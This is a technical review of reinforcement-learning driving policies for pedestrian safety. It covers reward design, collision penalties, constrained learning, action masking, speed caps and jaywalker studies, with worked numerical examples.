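If the true risk of a collision is one in a million per episode, 8,000 training episodes have less than a 1% chance of including one. Until a collision happens, a policy that takes the risk looks slightly better than one that waits. The penalty for a collision then outweighs everything else the car has learned about driving well.

Faster simulators only partly solve the problem. At the speed Aryan and colleagues report, 9 million drives would take a little over two hours, but training changes the policy thousands of times, and each change alters the risk. Trumpp and colleagues' training method also keeps learning stable by limiting how much any single error can change the network, so an estimate that has to reach −300,000 would need a huge number of updates.

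Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety limits belong outside the learned part of the system, and many later designs add constraints or block dangerous actions. In those designs, the reward still determines how the car drives whenever the limits don't apply.

### Cars that learn to stand still

A large collision penalty can also stop a car from driving at all. Early in training, the policy hits people often. With a penalty of 10, driving scores better than parking once the collision risk falls below about 10%, which the policy can soon achieve. With a penalty of 300,000, the risk would have to fall to about one collision in 290,000 crossings. A car that has learned to stay parked stops gathering the experience that would improve its driving.

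The most direct remedy is to penalize standing still, but the penalty can easily be too large. *Behavioral decision-making for urban autonomous driving in the presence of pedestrians* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2020) subtracts 10 for a collision and 1 for every tenth of a second that the car is stationary. One second of waiting therefore carries the same penalty as hitting someone, although a collision also ends the episode, so the car earns no further reward. A separate penalty of up to 3 per step for a time to collision under 3 seconds pushes the car toward caution. But a car that creeps forward at walking pace avoids the penalty for being stationary, so the reward favors creeping over a clear stop.

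As this reward would suggest, the car's score rose as it began to move, fell as it began to hit pedestrians, and then recovered. After 200 training episodes, the car completed seven of ten test drives without a collision, compared with four of ten for CARLA's rule-based driver. If the two drivers were equally safe, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the learned car's favor nearly one time in five.

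*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalizes only unnecessary stops. Its "fast driving" reward subtracts the same amount for an unnecessary stop as for failing to stop at a pedestrian crossing, and adds a moderate bonus for a correct stop. Leaving aside the separate collision penalty, the car scores best by stopping only when the chance that someone needs it to stop is above a threshold between one-third and one-half, depending on the size of the bonus. The woman at the curb in the earlier example had a 30% chance of crossing before she leaned forward and a 63% chance after, so the car would stop only once she leaned, when it should already have been slowing.

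Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the car improves. The car then drives plenty early in training, and the final reward reflects the real importance of a collision. Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) similarly raise the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and rough driving over the first 2% of training in *MILER*, so that the car doesn't settle on staying still. Their policy then drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km without human intervention, but the obstacles on the test track were stationary, so the test didn't show whether the policy would yield to pedestrians.

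### Crowded intersections and an unfamiliar layout

Mokhtari and Wagner trained their left-turning car among far more pedestrians than Trumpp and colleagues did. Their network receives three grids covering an area 20 meters long and 15 meters wide around the car, with cells 25 centimeters across. One grid marks the cells that the car and pedestrians occupy, and the other two hold the pedestrians' relative speeds and directions. The grids reach 16 meters ahead of the car's center, which is enough distance for the car to stop from its 36 km/h limit but not from 50 km/h.

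When everyone is more than 7 meters from the car's front corners, the reward depends only on the car's speed and progress toward its destination. When someone is closer, the reward depends on the distance between that person and the car. The car can therefore learn from every close approach, not only from collisions, which are rare.

One study compared three versions of the deep Q-network. The basic version tends to overestimate how well its actions will turn out, because it uses the same network to choose an action and to estimate that action's value. The second version uses a separate network for each step. The third does too, and it also replays experiences more often if its estimates for them were far off. All three trained for 450 episodes.

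Mokhtari and Wagner then tested the cars at a four-way intersection instead of the three-way one used in training, and performance barely changed.

| Method | Collision-free, familiar | Collision-free, unfamiliar | Fully successful, familiar | Fully successful, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rule-based driver | 38% | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Basic network | 99% | 99% | 82% | 85% |
| Separate networks | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
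| Separate networks with selective replay | 100% | 100% | 93% | 94% |

A fully successful episode also has no speeding and no timeout.

This result is encouraging, but the new intersection was an easier test than it sounds. The grids contain people and the car but no curbs, lanes or crosswalks, and the car follows a preset path, so the network had never relied on the old layout. The simulator also generated pedestrians the same way at both intersections. The experiment shows that the car can handle a new arrangement of similar pedestrians, but not whether it could handle people who behave differently.

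Slow driving also helped avoid collisions. The best version averaged about 12 km/h and took around half a minute to get through each intersection. At that speed, firm braking stops a car in less than a meter once the brakes act. This may be the right speed in a dense crowd, but it makes avoiding collisions much easier than it would be on an open street.

### Rewards that include the pedestrian

So far, the pedestrian matters to the car only as something to avoid hitting. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, give the pedestrian's progress a value of its own. They borrow an idea from social psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much a person values others' welfare compared with their own. An angle φ sets the balance:

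reward = cos φ × (car's reward) + sin φ × (pedestrian's reward)

The car's reward includes 40 for reaching its destination, −100 for a collision and a penalty for taking longer. The pedestrian's reward increases with their walking speed toward the far side and shrinks toward zero when the car is very close. It counts only if the pedestrian is crossing in front of the car. The angle φ sets the relative weight of the two rewards. At φ = 0° only the car's reward counts, and at 80° the pedestrian's reward has more than five times the weight of the car's.

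At first, every car drove aggressively, even with φ close to 90°. The cautious simulated pedestrian waited for the car, so the car rarely received the reward for letting someone cross. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crosses, in the first half of training and the cautious one in the second half.

They then tested ten policies, covering five values of the angle φ and two training methods, in two sets of 1,000 episodes. The pedestrian paid attention to the car in the first set and crossed without noticing it in the second. No policy had a collision in either set. But in the first set, the car with φ = 0° sped up to prevent the pedestrian from crossing, while the car with φ = 80° slowed early and let them cross. The collision counts therefore don't show that only the φ = 80° car yielded.

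The cars avoided every collision even though they can't brake harder than about 2.9 m/s² and some start at up to 54 km/h, from which they would need 38 meters to stop. This suggests that the tests rarely put a person close in front of a fast car.

The formula weakens the collision penalty as φ rises, because the penalty is part of the car's own reward. The penalty's effective size falls from 100 to 17 at 80° and would be zero at 90°. The most considerate setting therefore gives the least direct weight to avoiding collisions. Moving the penalty outside the weighting would fix this.

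Another approach is to penalize failing to yield directly in the reward. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) subtract 30 from the driver's reward for failing to yield at a zebra crossing and 40 for a collision. The penalty for forcing a pedestrian to wait is therefore three-quarters of the penalty for hitting them, and it applies even if nobody is harmed. They built the system to imitate human drivers, but the same penalty could be used to train a self-driving car if the designer can define exactly when the car has failed to yield.

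### Simpler rewards and less hurry

Some recent designs still combine many separate goals. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) has separate rewards for safety, speed and smoothness in pedestrian emergency braking, and a logical reasoning module sets their weights. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, went the other way and based nearly everything on one quantity, the percentage of the route completed:

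reward = route completed in this step × soft penalties − terminal penalty

Soft penalties for lesser faults, such as speeding, multiply the reward by a factor between 0 and 1. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one extra point, but the main loss is the reward the car would have earned on the rest of the route. The car can earn at most 100 points, and it can't earn more by waiting.

Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning driver, adds up separate rewards for matching a desired speed, position and direction. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there earns reward at every step. Jaeger and colleagues found that some cars trained with this reward learned to sit through green lights until the next red. When they used more data for each training update, cars trained with Roach's reward didn't drive at all on many routes, while cars trained with a simpler reward improved.

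The simpler reward also allowed training on 300 million steps, about 30 times as many as in earlier work. On a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes, the resulting policy's pedestrian-collision figure was 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach and 0.97 for Think2Drive, another reinforcement-learning system. A rule-based driver scored 0.00, but it drove more slowly and received advance information about each hazard, which the learned policy did not get and a real car wouldn't have.

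This reward penalizes a collision less as the car nears the end of its route. A collision at the start loses the car up to 101 points, including the extra one. With 2% of the route left, it loses only 3, although the pedestrian is just as badly hurt. The reward has no explicit penalty for waiting, but discounting makes later points count for less, so the car still learns to hurry.

Steinecker and colleagues, who built on this system, removed that pressure by setting the discount factor to exactly 1. A reward then keeps its full value however late it arrives, so the car gains nothing by rushing. But they also ended an episode if the car remained stationary, and gave it no reward for stopping short of its goal. That works on a track with fixed obstacles, where a stopped car is usually stuck. A car trained under the same rule among pedestrians would be punished for waiting while someone crossed.

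## What stops a policy from trading a person's safety for time?

A policy trained with a penalty for collisions will still risk one whenever the reward for saving time exceeds the expected penalty. Engineers can limit this by capping collisions during training, blocking dangerous actions while the car drives, restricting its speed, or writing traffic rules into the reward. These methods provide different guarantees, and all of them depend on assumptions that may not hold at a real crossing.

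### A cap on the collision rate

In constrained RL, the designer chooses the highest acceptable collision rate instead of a collision penalty:

maximize average reward, subject to collision rate ≤ cap

According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines the two goals in one score:

score = average reward − λ × (collision rate − cap)

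The multiplier λ (lambda) works like a collision penalty, except that the program sets it. After each round of training, the program measures the collision rate and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × (collision rate − cap), but never below 0

Suppose the cap is one collision in 1,000 episodes, the collision penalty λ starts at 10, and the step size for updating it is 1,000. If the car hits someone in 2% of episodes, λ rises by 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 19, to 29. With a delay penalty of 0.1 per second, as in the reward of Trumpp and colleagues, saving 3 seconds originally offset 3 percentage points of added collision risk. After the update, it offsets only about 1. *How to Learn from Risk* (2022) describes a version in which λ keeps rising until the policy stops violating the constraint.

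If the collision rate drops to 0.05%, the same update lowers λ by 0.5 and the car becomes slightly less cautious. The program gains nothing by staying below the cap, so if taking more risk saves time, training will push the collision rate back up toward it. Setting the cap to zero doesn't solve this, because λ could then only rise and the car could end up parked, as it can with any very large penalty.

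The standard update depends on the sum of past violations, so λ can lag behind the policy. *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* (2024) adds terms for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, which helps training meet the cap sooner and more smoothly.

Even a perfectly enforced cap only limits an average. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) defines the capped cost as an expectation over all the drives the policy produces. Suppose the car never hits the adults who make up 99% of training encounters, but hits one in ten of the children who run out in the other 1%. Its overall collision rate is 0.1%, exactly at the cap. If children run out in 5% of encounters on the road, the same policy will hit pedestrians at five times the permitted rate.

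*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a version in which λ depends on the situation, so it can be high when a child is near the curb and low on an empty street. This is closer to what a pedestrian needs, but the program still has to learn where the danger is, and can learn it only from situations that occur in training.

The program also has to measure the collision rate. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 collision-free episodes to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Every change to the policy makes the earlier measurement less relevant.

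Constraints can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) combines a limit on acceleration with a requirement to brake for visible pedestrians. If the car detects someone late, it can't satisfy both. A policy trained with only the acceleration limit hit more pedestrians than the expert driver it imitated, because it couldn't brake hard enough. When the pedestrian requirement took priority, there were no collisions. These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, but a reinforcement-learning policy with the same two constraints would face the same conflict.

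### Blocking dangerous actions

Action masking checks each action just before the car carries it out. In *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, Mokhtari and Wagner (2021) added such a check to their left-turning car. They also made the car's information about each pedestrian less accurate, with typical errors of 1 meter in position, 0.2 m/s in speed and 10 degrees in direction.

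The system repeats the following steps 15 times a second:

1. A neural network takes the last three noisy observations of each pedestrian and estimates their true position, speed and direction.
2. The policy uses these estimates to choose one of its four throttle settings.
3. A second network predicts where each pedestrian will be in half a second, and the system draws a straight line from here to there.
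4. A third network predicts the car's path over the same half second if it keeps the chosen setting.
5. If the two paths come within 0.5 meters of each other, the system replaces the chosen setting with full braking.

Mokhtari and Wagner tested each version of the car in 200 episodes at the intersection where it had trained.

| Version | Collisions | Timeouts | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
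| Policy alone | 6% | 10% | 24.6 s |
| With noise correction | 4% | 8% | 25.3 s |
| With collision check | 0% | 12% | 30.1 s |
| With both | 0% | 8% | 28.1 s |

At an unfamiliar intersection, the policy alone had collisions in 7% of episodes, and both versions with the check again had none. The improvement is very unlikely to be luck. If the check made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that all 12 collisions at the first intersection would involve the unchecked policy. But even with no collisions in 200 episodes, the true collision rate could be as high as 1.5%.

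Half a second is also a very short warning. At its speed limit of 36 km/h, the car travels 5 meters in that time. If someone is standing in the road, the check first triggers when they are about 5.5 meters from the bumper, but firm braking at 7 m/s² takes 7.1 meters, so the car would hit them at about 17 km/h. In the tests, the full system averaged only 12 km/h, slow enough to stop in time. The check therefore depends on the policy having already learned to drive slowly in a crowd. On a faster street, the check would need a longer window, and predictions would also be less reliable.

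If the system predicts a collision that would not have happened, the car brakes unnecessarily and loses time. If it misses a real one, the check does not stop the dangerous action. Suppose a child standing 1.5 meters from the car's path suddenly runs toward it at 3 m/s. The check has nothing to react to until the child moves, and half a second later the child is in front of the car. Pedestrians in the tests never moved faster than 1.8 m/s, and Mokhtari and Wagner acknowledge that a child darting into the street could still be hit.

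A safety check can test the car's planned action against many possible pedestrian movements instead of a single prediction. *Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles for Interacting With Pedestrians* (Jekl, Dabčević and colleagues, 2025) places a learned speed planner under a supervisor that prevents the car and the pedestrian from both being within 2 meters of the point where their paths cross. The supervisor samples up to 1,000 ways the pedestrian might speed up or slow down, using a model fitted to drone recordings from Germany. It then chooses the acceleration closest to the planner's that meets this constraint in every sample.

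The number of samples determines the strength of the guarantee:

samples ≥ (2 / ε) × (ln(1 / ν) + 1)

Here ε is the share of possible movements for which the constraint may still fail, and ν is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. Jekl and colleagues set ε to 5%, which is far too high for a car that meets pedestrians every day. Reducing ε to 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence would require about 1.6 million samples at every step. With 1,000 samples, the calculation usually took 10 to 20 of the 50 milliseconds available.

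The car had no collisions in 100 simulated encounters, though it started each one from a standstill. The method also assumes a single pedestrian whose position and speed the car measures without error. Within those limits, the supervisor has an advantage over a penalty because it was active throughout training, so it also protected simulated pedestrians from the policy's early mistakes.

Control barrier functions offer a related kind of check. The designer writes a formula that stays positive as long as the car is safe, for example

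h = distance to the person − braking distance

and blocks any action that makes h shrink too fast, say by more than 10% in a tenth of a second. A car at 36 km/h covers 1 meter in that time and needs 7.1 meters to stop. While the person is more than about 17 meters away, h is above 10 meters and the car may keep its speed. After that it has to brake, gently at first. If h starts out positive and every action obeys the rule, h stays positive and the car can always stop.

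This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average, but it assumes that the brakes work as expected, that the person doesn't approach the car, and that the formula includes them from the start. If someone steps out 5 meters ahead, h is immediately −2.1 meters and no action can make the car safe. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* also describes a safety layer that replaces the formula with a learned estimate of the danger and makes the smallest correction that keeps the estimate below a limit. This avoids writing the formula by hand, but errors in the estimate carry over into the safeguard.

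### Slowing down where someone could appear

To protect a person who is still hidden, the car has to slow down before there is anyone to detect. The stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed at which it can stop within a given distance:

speed cap = braking × (√(delay² + 2 × distance / braking) − delay)

Suppose a parked van hides part of the curb 10 meters ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the speed cap is 7 × (√(0.25 + 20/7) − 0.5) = 8.8 m/s, or about 32 km/h. The table gives the cap for other distances, and for a wet road where the brakes are half as effective.

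| Distance to hidden spot | Cap, dry road | Cap, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 15 m | 41 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 37 km/h |

The speed cap falls as the car approaches a parked van, and applied strictly it would bring the car almost to a halt beside every one. A designer therefore has to set a minimum for the cap, and the safety guarantee fails wherever the strict cap would be lower. If the car holds 32 km/h and someone steps out 5 meters ahead, it hits them at 30 km/h. At that speed, an adult has about a 17% risk of serious injury or death on Monfort and Mueller's injury curve.

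The formula also assumes that the car's sensors can reach as far as the hidden spot. In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo uses reinforcement learning to adjust the car's speed so that its braking distance stays within its sensors' range, including in bad weather.

A pedestrian looking at a phone is more likely to step out without checking, but a fixed formula treats everyone at the curb alike. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enacting Cautious Behaviours in Autonomous Driving System* (2021), Rosati Papini, Plebe and colleagues trained a network to choose a speed limit from which the car could still make an emergency stop in time if a distracted pedestrian crossed unexpectedly. The network sits on top of an existing driving system, so it doesn't have to learn to drive. The team trained it in simulation, then transferred it to a real vehicle.

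A bad policy can do less damage if the network can only lower the speed limit, because its worst error is to leave the original system driving as it would have anyway. But the learned limit has no safety guarantee of its own. If the network misjudges a pedestrian, the car may arrive too fast to stop.

### Falling back on written rules

Another safeguard is to let the learned policy act only where it seems likely to do better than a hand-written one. *Stochastic pedestrian avoidance for autonomous vehicles using hybrid reinforcement learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a rule-based driver that has four modes: keep speed, slow down, brake hard and speed up. The driver speeds up when it is too close to stop and tries to pass before the pedestrian arrives. A deep Q-network learned to choose among the same four modes. The network's choice replaces the rule-based one only if its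 estimated reward is more than 0.5 higher.

Li and colleagues tested both drivers on the same 1,000 simulated crossings in CARLA, including many deliberately dangerous ones.

| | Rules alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| All crossings without a collision | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| Pedestrians walking normally | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Faster, more erratic pedestrians | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| Average speed | 5.37 m/s | 5.38 m/s |

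The hybrid driver avoided 44 of the 56 collisions that the rules had caused and never failed where the rules succeeded. The learned policy alone did worse than the rules.

Most of the rule-based driver's collisions happened when the pedestrian appeared 2 to 3 seconds ahead. A car at the 29 km/h limit is then at least 16 meters away and can stop in about 5 meters at maximum braking, though Li and colleagues attribute these collisions to a lack of time to react. The collisions happened because the rules led to the wrong mode, a mistake that learning can correct. In some of the hybrid driver's remaining failures, the simulated pedestrian kept walking after the car had stopped.

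Li and colleagues state that the fallback keeps the hybrid from performing worse than the rules. Because the hybrid compares estimated rewards, this holds only if those estimates are accurate and the reward puts safety first. The reward subtracts 1 for a collision and 1 for every step the car stands still. The tests also assume that the car detects the pedestrian as soon as they enter the road, and that the pedestrian then keeps the same speed and direction.

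The quality of the rules also matters. When Aryan and colleagues added braking for pedestrians to their full-throttle driver, its collision rate barely changed, going from 33% to 35%. They attribute this to the car being able to brake but not steer around people. A fallback needs to drive competently on its own, since the car relies on it when the learned policy is least certain.

### Traffic rules in the reward

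The safeguards so far mostly prevent collisions, but a car can avoid a collision by making a pedestrian jump back. Fu and colleagues instead translated Chinese traffic laws and standards into three rules for the car: yield, slow down and brake. Each rule has a precise condition for when it applies, and the car's reward depends on whether it follows the rules that apply.

The policy trained with this reward had no yielding violations or collisions on the crossings reconstructed from Shanghai recordings. Human drivers had committed 102 yielding violations at these crossings, and a policy trained only to avoid collisions had 7 collisions. The new reward also cut time-integrated TTC by 32.2% compared with the collision-only policy. Fu and colleagues then removed the rules one at a time and found that the yielding rule was essential for preventing the most dangerous failures, the slowing rule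 helped the car respond earlier, and the braking rule made its driving smoother.

The abstract gives the number of violations but not the number of test crossings. *Pedestrian safety in an automated driving environment* (2023) extracted nearly 400 pedestrian conflicts from 8,000 trips in the same Shanghai study. If Fu and colleagues tested a similar number of crossings, the human drivers failed to yield in about a quarter of them, and the learned policy's true violation rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

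Fu and colleagues call their rewards "soft" because nothing blocks an action that breaks a rule. Suppose failing to yield loses 1 point and each second of waiting loses 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the car then scores higher by yielding only if the wait is shorter than 10 seconds. Someone walking at 0.8 m/s needs 17.5 seconds to cross a 14-meter road, so the car would score higher by cutting them off, provided it could do so without a collision. A larger penalty would raise the 10-second limit but not remove it.

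The exact numbers in the rules matter too. Laws use words such as "close" and "slow", which a program can't apply until someone chooses a distance and a speed. *From Ambiguity to Precision* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related study of a wider set of traffic rules, found that performance depended mainly on the values chosen for turn ranges, time margins and distances ahead.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, by He, Zou and colleagues, compares a safety reward, a constraint and limits on what the car may try during training. It recommends the reward if the designer can get it right, the constraint if not, and the limits if training itself must be safe. The flawed rewards found by Knox and colleagues suggest that getting the reward right is hard.

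### Do safeguards make cars too timid?

A car that brakes for every possible danger is safe but nearly useless, and some learned policies behave this way. *Can automated driving prevent crashes with distracted Pedestrians* (2022) compared three driving policies at crosswalks between intersections, using pedestrian speeds recorded in field surveys. With distracted pedestrians who changed speed sharply, the rule-based car had a 1.4% chance of a crash and a 5.1% chance of a serious conflict. The learned car was much safer but always braked hard, which wasted time. A hybrid used a rule-based acceleration value to limit the learned car's choices, and it outperformed both. It began slowing before it detected anyone, and the researchers considered the extra delay acceptable.

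The delays measured elsewhere are modest. Mokhtari and Wagner's full system took 3.6 seconds (about 15%) longer per turn than the policy alone, but it cut the collision rate from 6% to zero. That trade would be worthwhile even under Trumpp and colleagues' lenient reward, which equates one second with one percentage point of risk. The full system also timed out slightly less often than the policy alone. Noise correction cut the checked car's crossing time by 2 seconds, so some apparent excess caution comes from poor information. Li and colleagues' hybrid driver lost no speed.

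Jekl and colleagues found that giving more weight to the pedestrian's speed in the reward made the car yield more often and lengthened its trips. Slowing near pedestrians also uses more energy, although Cherubini, Papini and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Energy Costs of Safe Speed Policies in a Pedestrian-crossing Scenario* that a car can offset this by recovering energy when braking.

The objection is strongest for speed caps, because the car slows at every hidden spot and almost all of them are empty. Slowing from 50 to 32 km/h at 2 m/s², holding that speed for 10 meters and accelerating again at the same rate takes about 1.3 seconds longer than driving through at 50 km/h. Without the cap, the car would still be going 44 km/h when it hit someone who stepped out 10 meters ahead, with a 42% risk of serious injury or death. If a person steps out at that distance once in 100,000 passes,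 the cap adds about 87 hours of delay, spread over many trips, for each serious injury or death it prevents. At once in 10 million passes, it adds about a year. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on how well the car can tell a risky parked van from a harmless one.

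## What happens when people cross late, away from the crosswalk or out of sight?

A crosswalk gives a car a reason to slow down before anyone appears. A person who crosses somewhere else, or who emerges from behind a parked van, gives it much less notice. The shortest time-to-collision (TTC) from which a car can still stop is

shortest TTC = delay + speed / (2 × braking)

A car that takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes firmly at 7 m/s² can stop before reaching a pedestrian if the time to collision (TTC) is at least 1.1 seconds at 30 km/h or 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h. The review *Graph Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making Technology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early braking system, trained as a deep Q-network, whose collision rate reached zero when the TTC was longer than 1.5 seconds. That system faced a single pedestrian. Newer studies add crowds, jaywalkers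 and parked vehicles, and in some of them the car hits people even when it has enough time to stop.

### Jaywalkers the car can't pick out in advance

Aryan and colleagues trained one car and 12 pedestrians together on a map 120 meters square, with a four-way intersection, a T-junction and six crosswalks. At the start of each drive, the simulator gives every pedestrian a random tendency to jaywalk, between 0 and 1. A learned policy decides when the pedestrian goes and when she waits. Each time she goes, she jaywalks with a probability of

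0.25 × her tendency

so even the most reckless pedestrian uses a crosswalk three times out of four. The car can observe the people near it but not their tendencies.

In 500 test drives, the car reached its goal 78% of the time, hit someone 14% of the time and ran out of time in the remaining 8%. Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions. Dividing each group's share of collisions by its share of crossings gives the relative risk:

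(62 / 13) / (38 / 87) ≈ 11

A jaywalker was therefore about 11 times as likely to be hit, per crossing, as someone using a crosswalk.

Giving the car each pedestrian's hidden tendency toward recklessness probably wouldn't help much. The least reckless quarter of pedestrians jaywalked in 3.2% of crossings, and the most reckless quarter in 21.6%. Even for the most reckless quarter, a prediction that the pedestrian will use the crosswalk would be right nearly four times in five. Pedestrians' position and heading as they near the curb should be more useful, and the car can already observe those.

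### Faster near jaywalkers

To measure whether the car anticipates a crossing, Aryan and colleagues introduce the speed differential. Every tenth of a second, the program notes the car's speed and its distance from each pedestrian who is crossing. For any range of distances,

speed differential = average speed near jaywalkers − average speed near crosswalk users

Within 3 meters of pedestrians, the car averaged 29 km/h (8.08 m/s) near jaywalkers, almost its top speed of 30 km/h, and 20 km/h (5.43 m/s) near crosswalk users. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, an adult hit at 29 km/h has about a 15% risk of serious injury or death, compared with 7% at 20 km/h. The difference in the car's speed was 2.65 m/s within 3 meters and 0.8 to 1.6 m/s between 3 and 12 meters.

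Aryan and colleagues take the differential as a sign that the car did not anticipate the jaywalkers' crossings. That is probably part of the explanation, but a car that slowed at every crosswalk and ignored people would also have a positive differential. A better test would compare the car's speed at the same spot with and without a person about to cross.

The average also gives extra weight to cars that wait. A car that stops near a pedestrian for 3 seconds adds 30 readings of zero, while a car that drives past at 8 m/s spends about 0.75 seconds within 3 meters and adds seven or eight readings. If one car stops and four drive past without slowing, the average is about 4 m/s, which could be misread as a typical car slowing by half.

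The readings within 3 meters also come from fewer than one encounter in twenty, and they include the collisions. The car stayed at least 3.25 meters away in 95% of encounters with jaywalkers, and at least 3.49 meters away in 95% of encounters with crosswalk users.

The car began braking an average of 3.38 seconds after a jaywalker entered the road. Pedestrians in this simulation walk at 1 to 2 m/s, so by then the jaywalker had covered 3.4 to 6.8 meters, or roughly one to two lanes. The delay isn't a reaction time, because someone may step out while the car is still too far away to need to brake.

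### Did training the pedestrians make the car safer?

Aryan and colleagues report that training the car and pedestrians together reduced collisions by 30%, which is the drop from 20% to 14% mentioned earlier. They also tested every combination of car and pedestrians.

| Car trained among | Car tested among | Reached goal | Hit someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | Pedestrians who never wait | 65% | 20% |
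| Scripted pedestrians | Learned pedestrians | 65% | 16% |
| Learned pedestrians | Pedestrians who never wait | 76% | 16% |
| Learned pedestrians | Learned pedestrians | 78% | 14% |

The 30% reduction is the difference between the top and bottom rows, so both the car and the pedestrians have changed. Replacing only the car or only the pedestrians lowers the collision rate from 20% to 16%. Aryan and colleagues write that the 30% reduction holds even when the older car meets the learned pedestrians, but their figures for that comparison are 16% and 14%, a reduction of about 13%.

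The difference between 16% and 14% is ten drives out of 500. If the two cars were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The gap between 20% and 16% is more convincing, but chance would still produce it about one time in ten. The evidence that the new car is better at reaching its goal is much stronger, since the success rate rose from 65% to 76% among the same pedestrians.

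The two rows with pedestrians who never wait are the most useful to a manufacturer because they isolate what the car contributes. They don't measure how closely the learned pedestrians resemble real ones.

### Would collisions disappear if nobody jaywalked?

If jaywalkers account for 62% of collisions, having them all use crosswalks should prevent most of those collisions. Aryan and colleagues tested this by varying how often pedestrians jaywalk.

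| Share of crossings that are jaywalking | Reached goal | Hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 15% |
| 5% | 77% | 15% |
| 13% (usual setting) | 76% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 18% |
| 50% | 64% | 28% |

With no jaywalking, the car still hit someone in 15% of drives. If everyone had faced the same risk as crosswalk users in the main test, the rate would have been about 6% or 7%. Each drive ends at its first collision, so a car that avoids a jaywalker may go on to hit someone else, but this would add less than a percentage point to the rate.

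Aryan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. People who would have jaywalked may instead crowd the crosswalks, which the car also has to drive through. The test may also have used different pedestrians, since the results at the usual setting match those for pedestrians who never wait. Either way, the 62% share describes whom the car hits under one set of conditions and can't be used to predict how many collisions a fence along the curb would prevent.

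The rise from 15% to 18% could be due to chance, but the jump to 28% is too large for that. The car performs about equally well when anywhere from none to about a third of crossings are away from a crosswalk, and much worse when half are.

### Giving the car a forecast

Aryan and colleagues' car can learn to anticipate danger only from its rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making of autonomous vehicles in interactions with jaywalkers*, instead give the policy a separate module that predicts how an encounter with a jaywalker will end. The module compresses several kinds of data about the encounter into a summary, then estimates the probability of each level of severity. The policy can use this forecast to brake before the distance to the pedestrian or the time to collision (TTC) indicates danger.

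The team trained and tested the car in AnyLogic, a general-purpose simulation program, with jaywalkers and vehicles whose movements they matched to survey data from real roads. They compared driving policies at three volumes of jaywalkers. The ordinary policy was the least safe at the medium and high volumes, while the car with the forecast was the safest, and its advantage grew as the road got busier. Its "low TTC ratio", the share of time-to-collision values low enough to count as dangerous, stayed near 0.08. Its delay was about 8.1 seconds at medium volume and 8.5 seconds at high volume, the second shortest among the policies.

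These results suggest that a forecast helps most when several people might step out, and that it needn't slow the car much. But time to collision often misses close passes at crossings, so the low ratio doesn't rule them out.

*Modeling interaction policy of autonomous vehicle and pedestrian based on deep reinforcement learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to pedestrians' behavior. The self-driving car's collision rate first rose and then fell, while traffic moved more slowly throughout. A plausible explanation is that the car relies too heavily on pedestrians behaving as expected when they are only slightly erratic, and drives cautiously when they are obviously erratic.

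### People hidden behind a parked vehicle

A forecast based on a pedestrian's movements can't help while the car can't see her. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation in the CARLA simulator. The car drives toward a zebra crossing with a vehicle parked beside it. In some runs, a pedestrian is visible at first, disappears behind the vehicle and then crosses. In others, she stays hidden until she steps out. A large van hides her completely, and a smaller vehicle hides her partly.

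The tests use three levels of pedestrian traffic. The lightest has 10 pedestrians. The middle has 25, of whom 20% run at 6 km/h and 20% cross unexpectedly. The heaviest has 50, of whom 40% run and 30% cross unexpectedly.

The car controls only its throttle and brakes, and it works from a grayscale camera image instead of exact positions. It learns offline from 22,101 recorded steps from 100 drives, without trying out actions of its own. The recordings have no rewards, so the team's program adds them. The program checks for three warning signs: a pedestrian on the road, a crosswalk partly covered by vehicles, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. When the combined risk is high enough, the reward switches from favoring speed to penalizing the car for driving fast near a pedestrian.

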